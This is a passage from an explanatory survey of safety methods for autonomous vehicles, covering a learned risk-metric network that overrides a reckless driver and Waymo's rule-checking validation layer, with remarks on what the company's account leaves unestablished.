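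A network can instead learn risk from simulated outcomes, without data on human behaviour. In *Learned Risk Metric Maps for Kinodynamic Systems*, Allen, Xiao and Rus (2023) generated random obstacles, sampled states and controls, and trained a network to estimate risk from what the robot could observe nearby. They used its estimates to take over from a reckless driver of a car-like robot. The network estimated risk 20 to 100 times faster than two established safety methods and led to 5–15% fewer collisions, even though those methods had complete information about the obstacles. Such a network is trained to estimate the right quantity, risk itself, but its estimates need checking wherever the real obstacles differ from the generated ones.

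### Rule checks in a commercial service

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes a driving system built from a few large learned models, with an independent validation layer on board the car. This layer checks every trajectory the main system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision.

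Waymo prefers to learn from data what matters in its main system, and criticises "brittle human priors" there, but it keeps explicit limits on the system's output. It considers this arrangement non-negotiable for large-scale driving without a human. The arrangement resembles Motional's planner, which combines a learned score with a safety filter.

Waymo, however, calls its validation layer AI-based and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so an outsider can't tell which limits people wrote and which parts the system learned. Waymo also has a learned critic that looks for bad driving on the road and in simulation, including uncomfortable braking and traffic violations, and gives engineers feedback on the driving system.

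This is one company's account of its own product, so it doesn't establish what the rest of the industry does. We can't tell from Waymo's safety record how much the validation layer contributes, because the company doesn't compare the same cars with and without it. Waymo presents the layer as a set of hard limits on trajectories rather than a chance constraint with a stated δ. A car can obey every speed and distance limit and still have an unknown probability of hitting a cyclist its sensors failed to detect.
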